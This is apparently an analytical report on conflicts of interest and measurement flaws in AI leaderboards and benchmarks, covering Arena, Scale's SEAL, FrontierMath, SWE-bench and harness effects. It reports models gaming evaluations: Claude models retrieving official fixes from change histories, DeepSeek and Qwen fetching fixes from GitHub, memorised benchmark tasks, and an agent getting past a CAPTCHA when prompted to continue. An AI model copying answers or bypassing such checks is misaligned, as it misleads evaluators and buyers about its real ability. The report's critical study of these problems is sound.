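Companies that test unreleased models also get more data from Arena than researchers do. Researchers can download a portion of Arena's prompts, along with the votes and the pairs of models involved, but Arena withholds full conversation logs, citing privacy and methodological reasons. It shares conversation data with the companies, after removing personal information, "to help them improve their models". In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Arena conversations roughly doubled a model's win rate on a test derived from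 Arena prompts. They did not measure the effect of the samples Arena now sells, which may be too small to train on, but even a small sample would show a lab what kinds of question to prepare for.

Arena also decides what to rank. Its website now lists 13 leaderboards, for tasks from web search to video editing, and Angelopoulos plans more for professions such as law and medicine. Every new leaderboard has a winner that can advertise the result. If five equally good labs competed on 13 leaderboards with independent results, each lab would have about a 95% chance of coming first on at least one. Real results are not independent, and few labs make every kind of model, so the true chance is lower. But an operator can still please many customers at once by adding categories, and it can sell each new category as another product.

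Arena's newest category is alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. When Arena announced its October funding, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check this and released a preliminary ranking. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the ranking concentrates on doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. There is no sign that Arena picked these failings to suit a customer, and all three are worth measuring. But a list that gave more weight to flattery might have produced a different order. Arena could reduce suspicion by announcing the criteria for a new category before seeing any results.

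Fear of losing a client is the hardest influence to detect. Sacra infers from Arena's rapid growth that its early revenue came from a few large customers. Because they pay by use, an annoyed customer could cut its spending without cancelling a subscription. Yet Arena must decide things such a customer would care about, including when to retire a model and how harshly to criticise a company that breaks the rules.

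Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes the same pressure on evaluators who depend on labs for access. He criticises an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, and argues that such a standard can't address the influence of possible future work. In his invented example, an evaluator writes a favourable report because he worries that a lukewarm one will mean no further invitations. The example explains the incentive well, but it is not evidence of how any real evaluator has behaved.

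Arena's public rebuke of Meta over Llama 4 Maverick is the best evidence that it will confront a large lab. But Arena issued that rebuke in April 2025, five months before it had a paid service to sell. A similar rebuke of a major customer today would be much more reassuring.

### Design Arena and Artificial Analysis

Design Arena, which launched in July 2025, has the same business model as Arena. It asks people to compare websites, games, logos, videos and other creative work made by AI. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue reached $60 million in July 2026, when it had only about ten employees. Most of the money comes from a few leading AI labs, which pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences, diagnostic analysis and benchmarking on launch day. The site is free for its 5.3 million users. If the estimate is right, Design Arena may depend even more heavily than Arena on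 a handful of the companies it ranks.

Design Arena's *Methodology* promises to hide the models' identities, select models at random and give every vote equal weight, with "no filtering or editorial adjustment". It does not mention that labs are the company's customers. Arena is more open about this and states in its FAQ that it supports itself by selling evaluations to model labs and other businesses.

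According to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*, Design Arena also gives labs a console that shows how their models are performing, and its terms let it sell users' content and share it with model providers for benchmarking and model improvement. Sacra concludes that the blind, random voting helps but does not remove the incentive problem. With ten employees, Design Arena can hardly put its sales staff and its ranking staff in separate departments, as a larger company could.

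Design Arena's scores are also less precise than Arena's. Design Arena usually treats a score as preliminary until a model has about 200 comparisons, while Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. The two companies use the same scale, so the formula from the previous section gives a measurement error of about 25 points at 200 comparisons. The real error is probably larger, because Design Arena takes up to five votes from one person on the same four designs, and those votes are not independent. Luck can therefore easily reverse the order of two similar models around launch day, when labs most want a good result to publish.

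Artificial Analysis tests models itself and measures the companies that host them. Sacra describes an enterprise product called Optima, which combines quality benchmarks with data on cost, latency and the performance of individual providers. A business choosing a model has good reason to want accurate figures, so revenue from these buyers creates less pressure to please the labs. But the labs and hosting companies could use the same market data, and large sales to them would give Artificial Analysis much the same conflict that Arena has.

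### Private tests from companies that sell training data

Scale AI has a different conflict because it sells training data to the labs whose models it ranks on its SEAL leaderboards. Scale writes the questions, keeps them secret and has its own experts assess the answers. It also builds tests that labs quote in their launch announcements, such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

Keeping test questions secret helps stop labs from training on them. But Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that secrecy creates new risks when the company that writes the test also sells training data. They reproduce a page on which Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was ranking both companies' models. A firm in that position has an incentive to write questions that suit its clients, and outsiders would struggle to notice because they can't see the questions.

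They also argue that rankings can be biased without anyone acting in bad faith. If the people who write example answers for a lab's training data later help grade its model, they may honestly think its answers are better because it has learned to answer the way they do. The test questions may also resemble the training material because the same company produced both.

Bansal and Maini simulated two data companies to estimate the size of the effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o stood in for the experts at one company, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those at the other. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which response was better.

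| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The model trained on GPT-4o's answers had an Elo score of 1003 when GPT-4o was the judge and 959 when Claude was. Its rival gained the 44 points it lost, which turned a 7-point lead into an 81-point deficit, a much larger gap than leads that labs celebrate on Arena.

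The experiment shows that the two judges disagree, but not which of them is biased. GPT-4o might be impartial and Claude strongly biased, or Claude might be right that the Claude-trained model is better. If the two were equally biased, an impartial judge would prefer that model about 55% of the time. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. The difference comes from their formula, though they suggest it may reflect how the two models evaluate answers. Each judge gave 803 verdicts, so the gap between the judges is 93 verdicts whichever model's wins one counts. The percentages differ only because the researchers divided 93 by different totals.

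Real annotators would probably produce a smaller effect. In the simulation, one AI model wrote all of a company's training answers and then did all of its judging, whereas a data company employs many people with different tastes. Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in the SEAL rankings of the time. Maini may also have had an interest in the subject, since he was affiliated with DatologyAI, which sells tools for selecting training data. Their argument is a good reason to ask whether Scale keeps its graders apart from its data writers, but it doesn't show that the SEAL rankings were wrong.

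Since then Scale has gained a second conflict. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Three months later Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that ranks models by votes from people in more than 100 countries and can break the rankings down by region, profession and age. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a Scale product manager saying that the voters are unpaid volunteers who see free access to expensive models as a perk. A broad group of voters should reduce the influence of any one team of experts, though it would help less if many of them also wrote training data for Scale. It does not remove the conflict created by Meta's stake.

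### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P have a similar conflict, because the companies and banks that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. A few large banks brought them much of this business and could find out in advance how to design a security that would just earn the top rating. If one agency was too strict, the banks could go to another. The agencies had also argued that they would never risk their reputations to please a client.

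Like a credit rating agency, Arena depends on a few large customers and gives them feedback before publication. But a bond issuer buys the rating itself, and the agency's analysts use their judgement to decide it. Arena ranks public models without charge, and its scores come from outsiders who don't know whose answers they are reading, so its staff have far less opportunity to favour a client. Scale's SEAL leaderboards are closer to the agencies because experts grade the answers.

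In one respect, Arena is harder to hold to account than a credit rating agency. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will repay, so enough defaults on highly rated bonds will eventually expose a bad agency. An Arena score predicts only how Arena's voters will choose, so no comparable event outside the website could prove it wrong.

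## What happens when an AI lab builds, funds or retires a benchmark its own models are graded on?

OpenAI has paid for one prominent benchmark, built another, and recommended a third before withdrawing its support, while its own models competed on all three. Its technical criticisms of these tests were mostly sound, and other groups found some of the same faults. But it chose which tests to audit and which scores to put at the top of its launch posts. Since 2024 it has published too little for outsiders to tell whether those choices helped its models.

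### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. The model answers with a short Python function, and a program checks its output. This leaves little room for favouritism in grading, so the main worry is who has already seen the answers.

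In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, where every other model had scored around 2% or less. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and it can see all of the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. A rival lab could therefore get the same access only if OpenAI agreed.

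Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it admits that many of them did not know. A contractor wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch AI did not tell the contractors even on the day of the o3 announcement, and that most of them had expected the questions and answers to stay private. This was a failure of disclosure whether or not it affected o3's score.

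It is unclear whether the access helped o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but a lab can also benefit from a test by scoring several versions of a model on it and keeping the best, much as companies did on Chatbot Arena. The contractor had heard that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which could mean choosing between versions in this way, but hearsay is weak evidence.

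The 50 withheld solutions were meant to provide a check, but Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published its statement, so nobody could have used it to test the December score at the time. Even now, comparing a model's scores on the 50 problems and the other 250 would reveal only a large advantage. If a model solves about half of all the problems, chance alone could easily make the two scores differ by up to 15 percentage points.

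*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o3 scored around 10% in Epoch AI's own test, published on 18 April 2025, far below OpenAI's figure of 25%. BusinessGhana attributes the gap to computing power. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computation for each answer, and the version OpenAI released had less. OpenAI had disclosed the difference by including a lower score in its December results, but someone who remembered only the 25% would have expected a much stronger product. The gap is not a sign of leaked answers, since a model that had memorised them would hardly need so much computation.

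The benchmark also contained many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42%. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338. Earlier human reviews had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied (2026).

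These mistakes allow a rough test for leaked answers, because a model that had learned the official solutions would have repeated some of the wrong ones and received credit for them. According to OpenAI's launch posts, correcting the problems in the three easier tiers raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 51.7% to 85.3%. The score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by Google, which had no such access, rose from 36.9% to 59.6%. If the corrected problems are about as hard as the others, both models had been getting credit on only 6% to 7% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 therefore shows no sign of having learned the wrong answers. The estimate is crude because OpenAI may have changed its test settings between April and July. The test also can't detect whether a lab used the problems only to choose between versions of a model.

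Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. By July 2026 an Anthropic model led OpenAI's best on the hardest tier, by 87.8% to 83%. The gap is two problems out of 41, too small for either company to claim much from it, but OpenAI has not stayed in first place despite owning most of the questions. Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page. It also lists a $70,000 grant for improvements to FrontierMath from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

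### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI began using SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. It soon found tasks that a competent programmer could not pass. In one, the hidden tests required a warning message with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model was not given.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, working with the benchmark's creators. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark.

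OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version, compared with 16% on the old one. OpenAI had roughly doubled its own model's score by deleting questions, but it had good evidence for the change. Scores rose within each difficulty group, so OpenAI had not simply kept the easy tasks. It also published the developers' labels for all the screened tasks, so anyone could dispute a deletion. Rivals' models benefited from the change as well.

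The company also has conflicting interests in these scores. A high score helps sell a model, but in a safety assessment a low score is convenient because a model that seems incapable needs fewer safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI complained that the original benchmark underestimated what models could do, which is a more dangerous error for safety than overestimating it.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other labs to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised.

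OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task had not mentioned. One of these came from a code change that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task described only one of the bugs, so models that fixed it correctly failed the tests for the other two. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

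The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because its model struggled with them, not the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. Even so, if those tasks really were impossible, a perfect programmer would have scored at most 83.6%, and the leading models were already within three points of that.

Some models were passing tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one Django task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task had not clearly asked for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was probably added around Django 4.1. This information seems to have come from its training data.

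OpenAI then looked for the same problem in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the official solution and up to 15 turns to draw information out of the model being tested. One model judged how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three tested models could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini recited the task description and the fix when given only the task's identification number.

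OpenAI's examples are convincing evidence of contamination, but it didn't publish rates, so readers can't tell whether Gemini had memorised five tasks or 200, or which model's score had gained most. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text were probably contaminated, because the tasks came from public code. Labs still used the benchmark to promote their models for the next 18 months.

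By retiring the whole benchmark, OpenAI avoided a bias toward its own model, o3. If it had deleted only the flawed tasks found in the audit, it would have removed questions because o3 had failed them, which would have raised o3's score more than that of a rival that struggled with different tasks.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI, in which Meta owns a large stake, had released it in September 2025 with 731 public tasks and kept further sets private. The public tasks came from projects whose licences require companies that reuse the code to share their own work on the same terms, which Scale AI hoped would reduce contamination. It reported that the top models scored around 23%, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's contamination test found fewer and milder cases on the new benchmark, and no model could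 reproduce a complete solution.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the non-profit also adopted the test for its public dashboard because developers were already switching to it. But by April 2026 the labs had doubts about it. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI put an asterisk beside its SWE-Bench Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5, with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

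The first detailed criticism of SWE-Bench Pro came from Datacurve, a startup launching a rival coding benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve had drawn 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and run ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests had accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of cases and rejected a correct one in 24%. These must be shares of all the runs reviewed, since they add up to the overall error rate of about a third. The benchmark therefore understated the models' success rates by about 15 points on average.

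Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and it reported error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% for its own tests. It published its tasks, run records and harness, so others can check the work. The effective sample is smaller than 900 runs, because one badly written test can spoil all 30 runs of a task.

Datacurve also found that models could look up the answers, because each task came with the project's full change history, including the official fix. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 retrieved the fix in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, including about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. AI Engineer, a conference site, gives the same 18% and 25% from a Datacurve talk but describes them as attempts, so it is uncertain how many answers Claude copied.

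The difference could be large enough to change a ranking. In April, Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro by 64.3% to 58.6%. If 18% of Opus's passes had come from copying, removing them would cut its score to about 53%. The real correction is probably smaller, because Opus might have solved some of those tasks anyway and Anthropic may have used a different test set-up.

In mid-June, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because models could copy SWE-Bench Pro's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the index score of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 65 to 76 when running GPT-5.5. That put Codex ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, but behind Claude Code with the newer Fable 5, which came first with 77. The change helped OpenAI, but an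 outside company made it, three weeks before OpenAI published its own criticism of SWE-Bench Pro.

That criticism came on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, based on the tasks, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times before a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

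Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder mentions a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions.

Scale had fixed some faults itself. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* records that it removed outdated tests in February, including some that worked only in 2025. Scale also disagreed with OpenAI about what makes a good task. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists discarding ambiguous or underspecified issues as a weakness of earlier benchmarks. Vague requests are realistic, but pairing one with a strict hidden test is unfair to a model that makes a different reasonable choice.

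OpenAI's count also has weaknesses. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and they could read the filter's analysis, though only after forming their own view. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling them would have shown how often they called a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter had missed. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, though it had in 2024, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

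The missing labels matter because of the scores at that date. OpenAI's launch post for its new models, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), appeared the day after the audit and included these results.

| Model | Maker | SWE-Bench Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 69.2% |
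| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 54.2% |

Anthropic's top scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The engineers judged 65.9% of the tasks sound and found that another 9.4% mainly had tests that were too lenient. A model that passed all of these tasks and no others would score 75.3%. Fable 5 scored 80%, so it must have passed at least 34 tasks whose main fault was an overly strict test or a poor description. Using the agents' more cautious count, the minimum is 24.

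Fable 5 may have remembered those solutions or found them in the project's history, which would make Anthropic's lead partly false. It may also be good at guessing what a project's developers would want, or the engineers may have been too quick to call tasks broken. In either of those cases, much of the lead would be real. Fable 5 passed about 113 more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the disputed tasks could account for all of that difference or almost none of it. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by releasing the labels.

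The timing of OpenAI's criticism attracted comment. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* connects the audit of 8 July with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol the next day. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) adds that Anthropic had relaunched Fable 5 days earlier. In *GPT-5.6*, Willison (2026) suggests that Fable 5's large lead on SWE-Bench Pro "may help explain" the timing.

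The timing may reflect self-interest, but the dates alone do not establish a motive. A company has a legitimate reason to finish checking a test before publishing new scores on it. OpenAI left the unflattering results in its launch table, and Datacurve and Artificial Analysis had already criticised the benchmark.

Even a sound audit can contribute to a biased comparison of models if a lab audits only the tests on which it is losing. The day after the audit, OpenAI celebrated a record on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% and the best Anthropic model in OpenAI's table scored 69.7%. OpenAI has not published a comparable audit of DeepSWE. DeepSWE may well be the better test, as Datacurve's figures suggest, but OpenAI has less reason to look for its faults.

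### Launch posts

Labs have even more freedom with tests they never release. For example, OpenAI discloses little about the tasks in Expert-SWE, the internal coding benchmark in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), except its own estimate that they would take a person a median of about 20 hours. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.7 also included an internal coding evaluation, which compared the model only with its predecessor.

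Secrecy protects a test from contamination, and after its February audit OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks. Labs also have a legitimate reason to leave rivals out, since testing a competitor's model usually means sending the questions to the competitor's servers. A comparison with the lab's previous model under the same conditions can show that the new one has improved, but a buyer can't use it to judge which company's model is better.

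When a lab keeps a test private, outsiders can't check whether it favours particular models, even if the lab includes rivals' models. In July, OpenAI published results for an internal set of management consulting tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.2% and the best rival 35.5%. The secret questions on Scale's SEAL leaderboards create the same problem.

A lab can also choose which public benchmark results to feature. heise online noted in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* that several benchmarks in OpenAI's launch post had no scores for competing models. The post's full tables have 37 rows, of which 24 include a competitor, and a competitor beat GPT-5.5 in 11 of those. The summary table has eight rows that include a competitor, and GPT-5.5 lost in only one. A random draw of eight rows from the 24 would include at most one loss less than 3% of the time.

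OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement was selective, as advertisements usually are, though it did include the less flattering results below the summary. The summary left out SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended to the whole industry two months earlier. The text gave GPT-5.5's score of 58.6% and said the model solved more tasks than previous models. Opus 4.7's higher score of 64.3% appeared only in the tables at the end.

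A lab can have fair reasons to leave competitors' scores out of its comparisons. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 off a chart for GeneBench Pro, a genetics benchmark, because the model refuses most of the questions. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have let OpenAI's model win easily. OpenAI also left out other labs' scores on a customer-service test because those labs had adjusted the prompts and OpenAI had not.

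Readers have more trouble noticing when models are tested with unequal resources. In its GPT-5.6 post, OpenAI credits Sol with a record 92.2% on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web. The table shows that this score belongs to Sol Ultra, a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. Sol scored 90.4% in the ordinary setting, and the best rival listed scored 88%. The extra agents therefore widened OpenAI's lead from 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points.

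A longer time limit had a bigger effect on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. According to the text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours, while GPT-5.5 scored 15.1% with two hours. Sol's success rate was therefore about two thirds higher under the same limit, but the table lists its six-hour score beside GPT-5.5's two-hour score, which makes it look more than twice as high.

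## How much does the harness change a score, and whom does it favour?

Changing only the harness often moves a model's coding score by a few points, but a harness that suits a model poorly can lower its score by 20 points or more and reverse a ranking. Different harnesses favour different models, and a lab's own harness is not always the best one for its models. A leaderboard operator can therefore favour one company through the choice of harness alone, perhaps without knowing it.

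### One coding task, step by step

*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides a harness into three procedures. The first builds the context, which is everything the model sees at a given step. The second carries out the action the model chooses and collects the result. The third determines whether to repeat these steps or end the run. Each procedure can suit some models better than others.

A harness starts a coding task by sending the model a system prompt and a description of the available tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this opening text at 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The harness resends this text at every step, so its length affects the cost of the whole run.

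To edit a file in mini-SWE-agent, the model writes an ordinary shell command, while other harnesses expect a structured request with named fields. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, often left out a required field when it used the editor in OpenHands, another open-source harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenHands ended 55 runs because the model kept repeating a failed action, and Kimi's incomplete edits accounted for 48 of them. On one task, Kimi finished its design but sent the same faulty edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

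The conversation grows as the model works, and the harness controls what stays in it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with room for only 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks with the version that sent the full conversation. It solved 72 with the other version, which shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Most current models have far more room, so the usual effect is probably smaller. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the conversation, ran out of room in 11 of 45 attempts with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Most of those attempts were at tasks the model also failed in other harnesses.

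A single response can also reach the length limit. Claude Code then asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. On a set of 445 tasks, 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts in OpenCode ended with a response that had reached the limit, and all but one failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although chance could explain an increase of that size. A harness that doesn't continue long responses disadvantages models that reason at length.

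Time limits can apply to single commands as well as to the whole task. PI, a harness with only four basic tools, has no default limit for a command, so one that never finishes can use up the run. Li and colleagues counted 34 such cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reduced the risk by setting its own limit on more than half of its commands. Kimi K3 set no limit on an image-editing command that never finished. In PI, it received no further output and failed when the task's 40 minutes ran out. In openJiuwen, another harness, the same mistake produced a timeout after five minutes, and Kimi K3 found the cause and passed.

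Computing resources can have a similar effect. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the AI company AI21, in which the pass rate changed with computing resources and random seeds even when the model and harness stayed the same. It also cites similar noise that Anthropic found in its own evaluations. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has since run its tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory to find limits that no longer affect the score. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still occasionally hit the time and output limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and the team had not turned on a longer output setting that might have helped. OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs help fund these leaderboard runs with grants.

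Finally, some harnesses prompt the model to continue after it decides to stop. On one web task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and asked the user to solve it. Two harnesses ended the run there with no credit. openJiuwen twice prompted the model to continue, and the model then transcribed the audio version of the puzzle, got past it and earned full marks, although many buyers would prefer the agent that stopped.

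### A ranking that reverses

Li and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Two of the models swapped ranks depending on the harness.

| | OpenHands | PI | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.14% | 30.16% | 43.65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.21% | 60.32% | 54.76% |
| Harness's average | 53.17% | 45.24% | 49.21% |

A leaderboard that used OpenHands would put Anthropic's model 8 points ahead. One that used PI would put OpenAI's model 30 points ahead.

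A high score in one harness is not enough to show favouritism, because the model may be good everywhere or the harness may help every model. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, remove both effects with a quantity called the interaction residual:

I(m, h) = Q(m, h) − Q(m) − Q(h) + Q

The residual for model m in harness h is Q(m, h) − Q(m) − Q(h) + Q, where Q(m, h) is the model's score in that harness, Q(m) is the model's average over all harnesses, Q(h) is the harness's average over all models, and Q is the overall average. For Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands, the residual is 57.14 − 43.65 − 53.17 + 49.21, or about 9.5 points. GPT-6 Astra has the same residual in PI, and the other two pairings have −9.5. Moving both models from OpenHands to PI therefore shifts the gap between them by four times 9.5, or 38 points, in GPT-6 Astra's favour.

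The residual measures how well a pairing of model and harness does compared with the other models and harnesses in the table, so adding a third harness would change it. It is also not evidence of anyone's motive. Li and colleagues did not isolate the feature of PI that hurt Claude's score, and nobody has suggested that PI's developers meant to hurt it.

Luck also affects the scores, because each model attempted each task only once per harness. When Liu and Han reran hard coding tasks under identical conditions, typically 13% of the outcomes changed. If that rate applies here, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about three tasks from luck alone. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, so it might disappear in a rerun. GPT-6 Astra's 19-task lead in PI and the 24-task swing between the harnesses are both far too large to be explained by luck.

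### How large the effect usually is

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large-scale attempt to separate the effects of models from those of harnesses. It found that such comparisons had rarely been possible, because earlier researchers had tested four or more of the project's models in the same harness on only two of its nine benchmarks. The team carried out 21,730 runs on a system that can run any agent through a small programming interface, uses hundreds of virtual machines at once, and records every model call and its cost.

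On a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to run in BrowserUse and GPT-5 cost $171 in SeeAct, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Specialised harnesses usually beat the team's general-purpose one, winning 11 of 12 comparisons on a short version of SWE-bench Verified and 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing research papers.

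The team also used a language model to search the logs for faults and found that a harness supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test examples in its prompt. The team discarded those results. Under another benchmark's instructions, models had to leave the answer blank if they could not find it, but the harness's instructions were to report this differently. Some models lost marks for giving an explanation instead of a blank, a kind of fault that hurts cautious models more than those that guess.

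*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a larger difference on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. After publishing his predictions, Starace tested five models in three harnesses. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between harnesses and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Dividing the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer helped Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's or Google's. However, the 28-point figure excludes attempts that a software defect may have spoiled, and counting those as failures halves it. The simplest harness also had different web tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this.

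Many of these studies ran each combination only once, so the differences they report are partly due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points even when the setup stayed the same. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and cut off web access after 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in early runs had fetched the official fix from GitHub.

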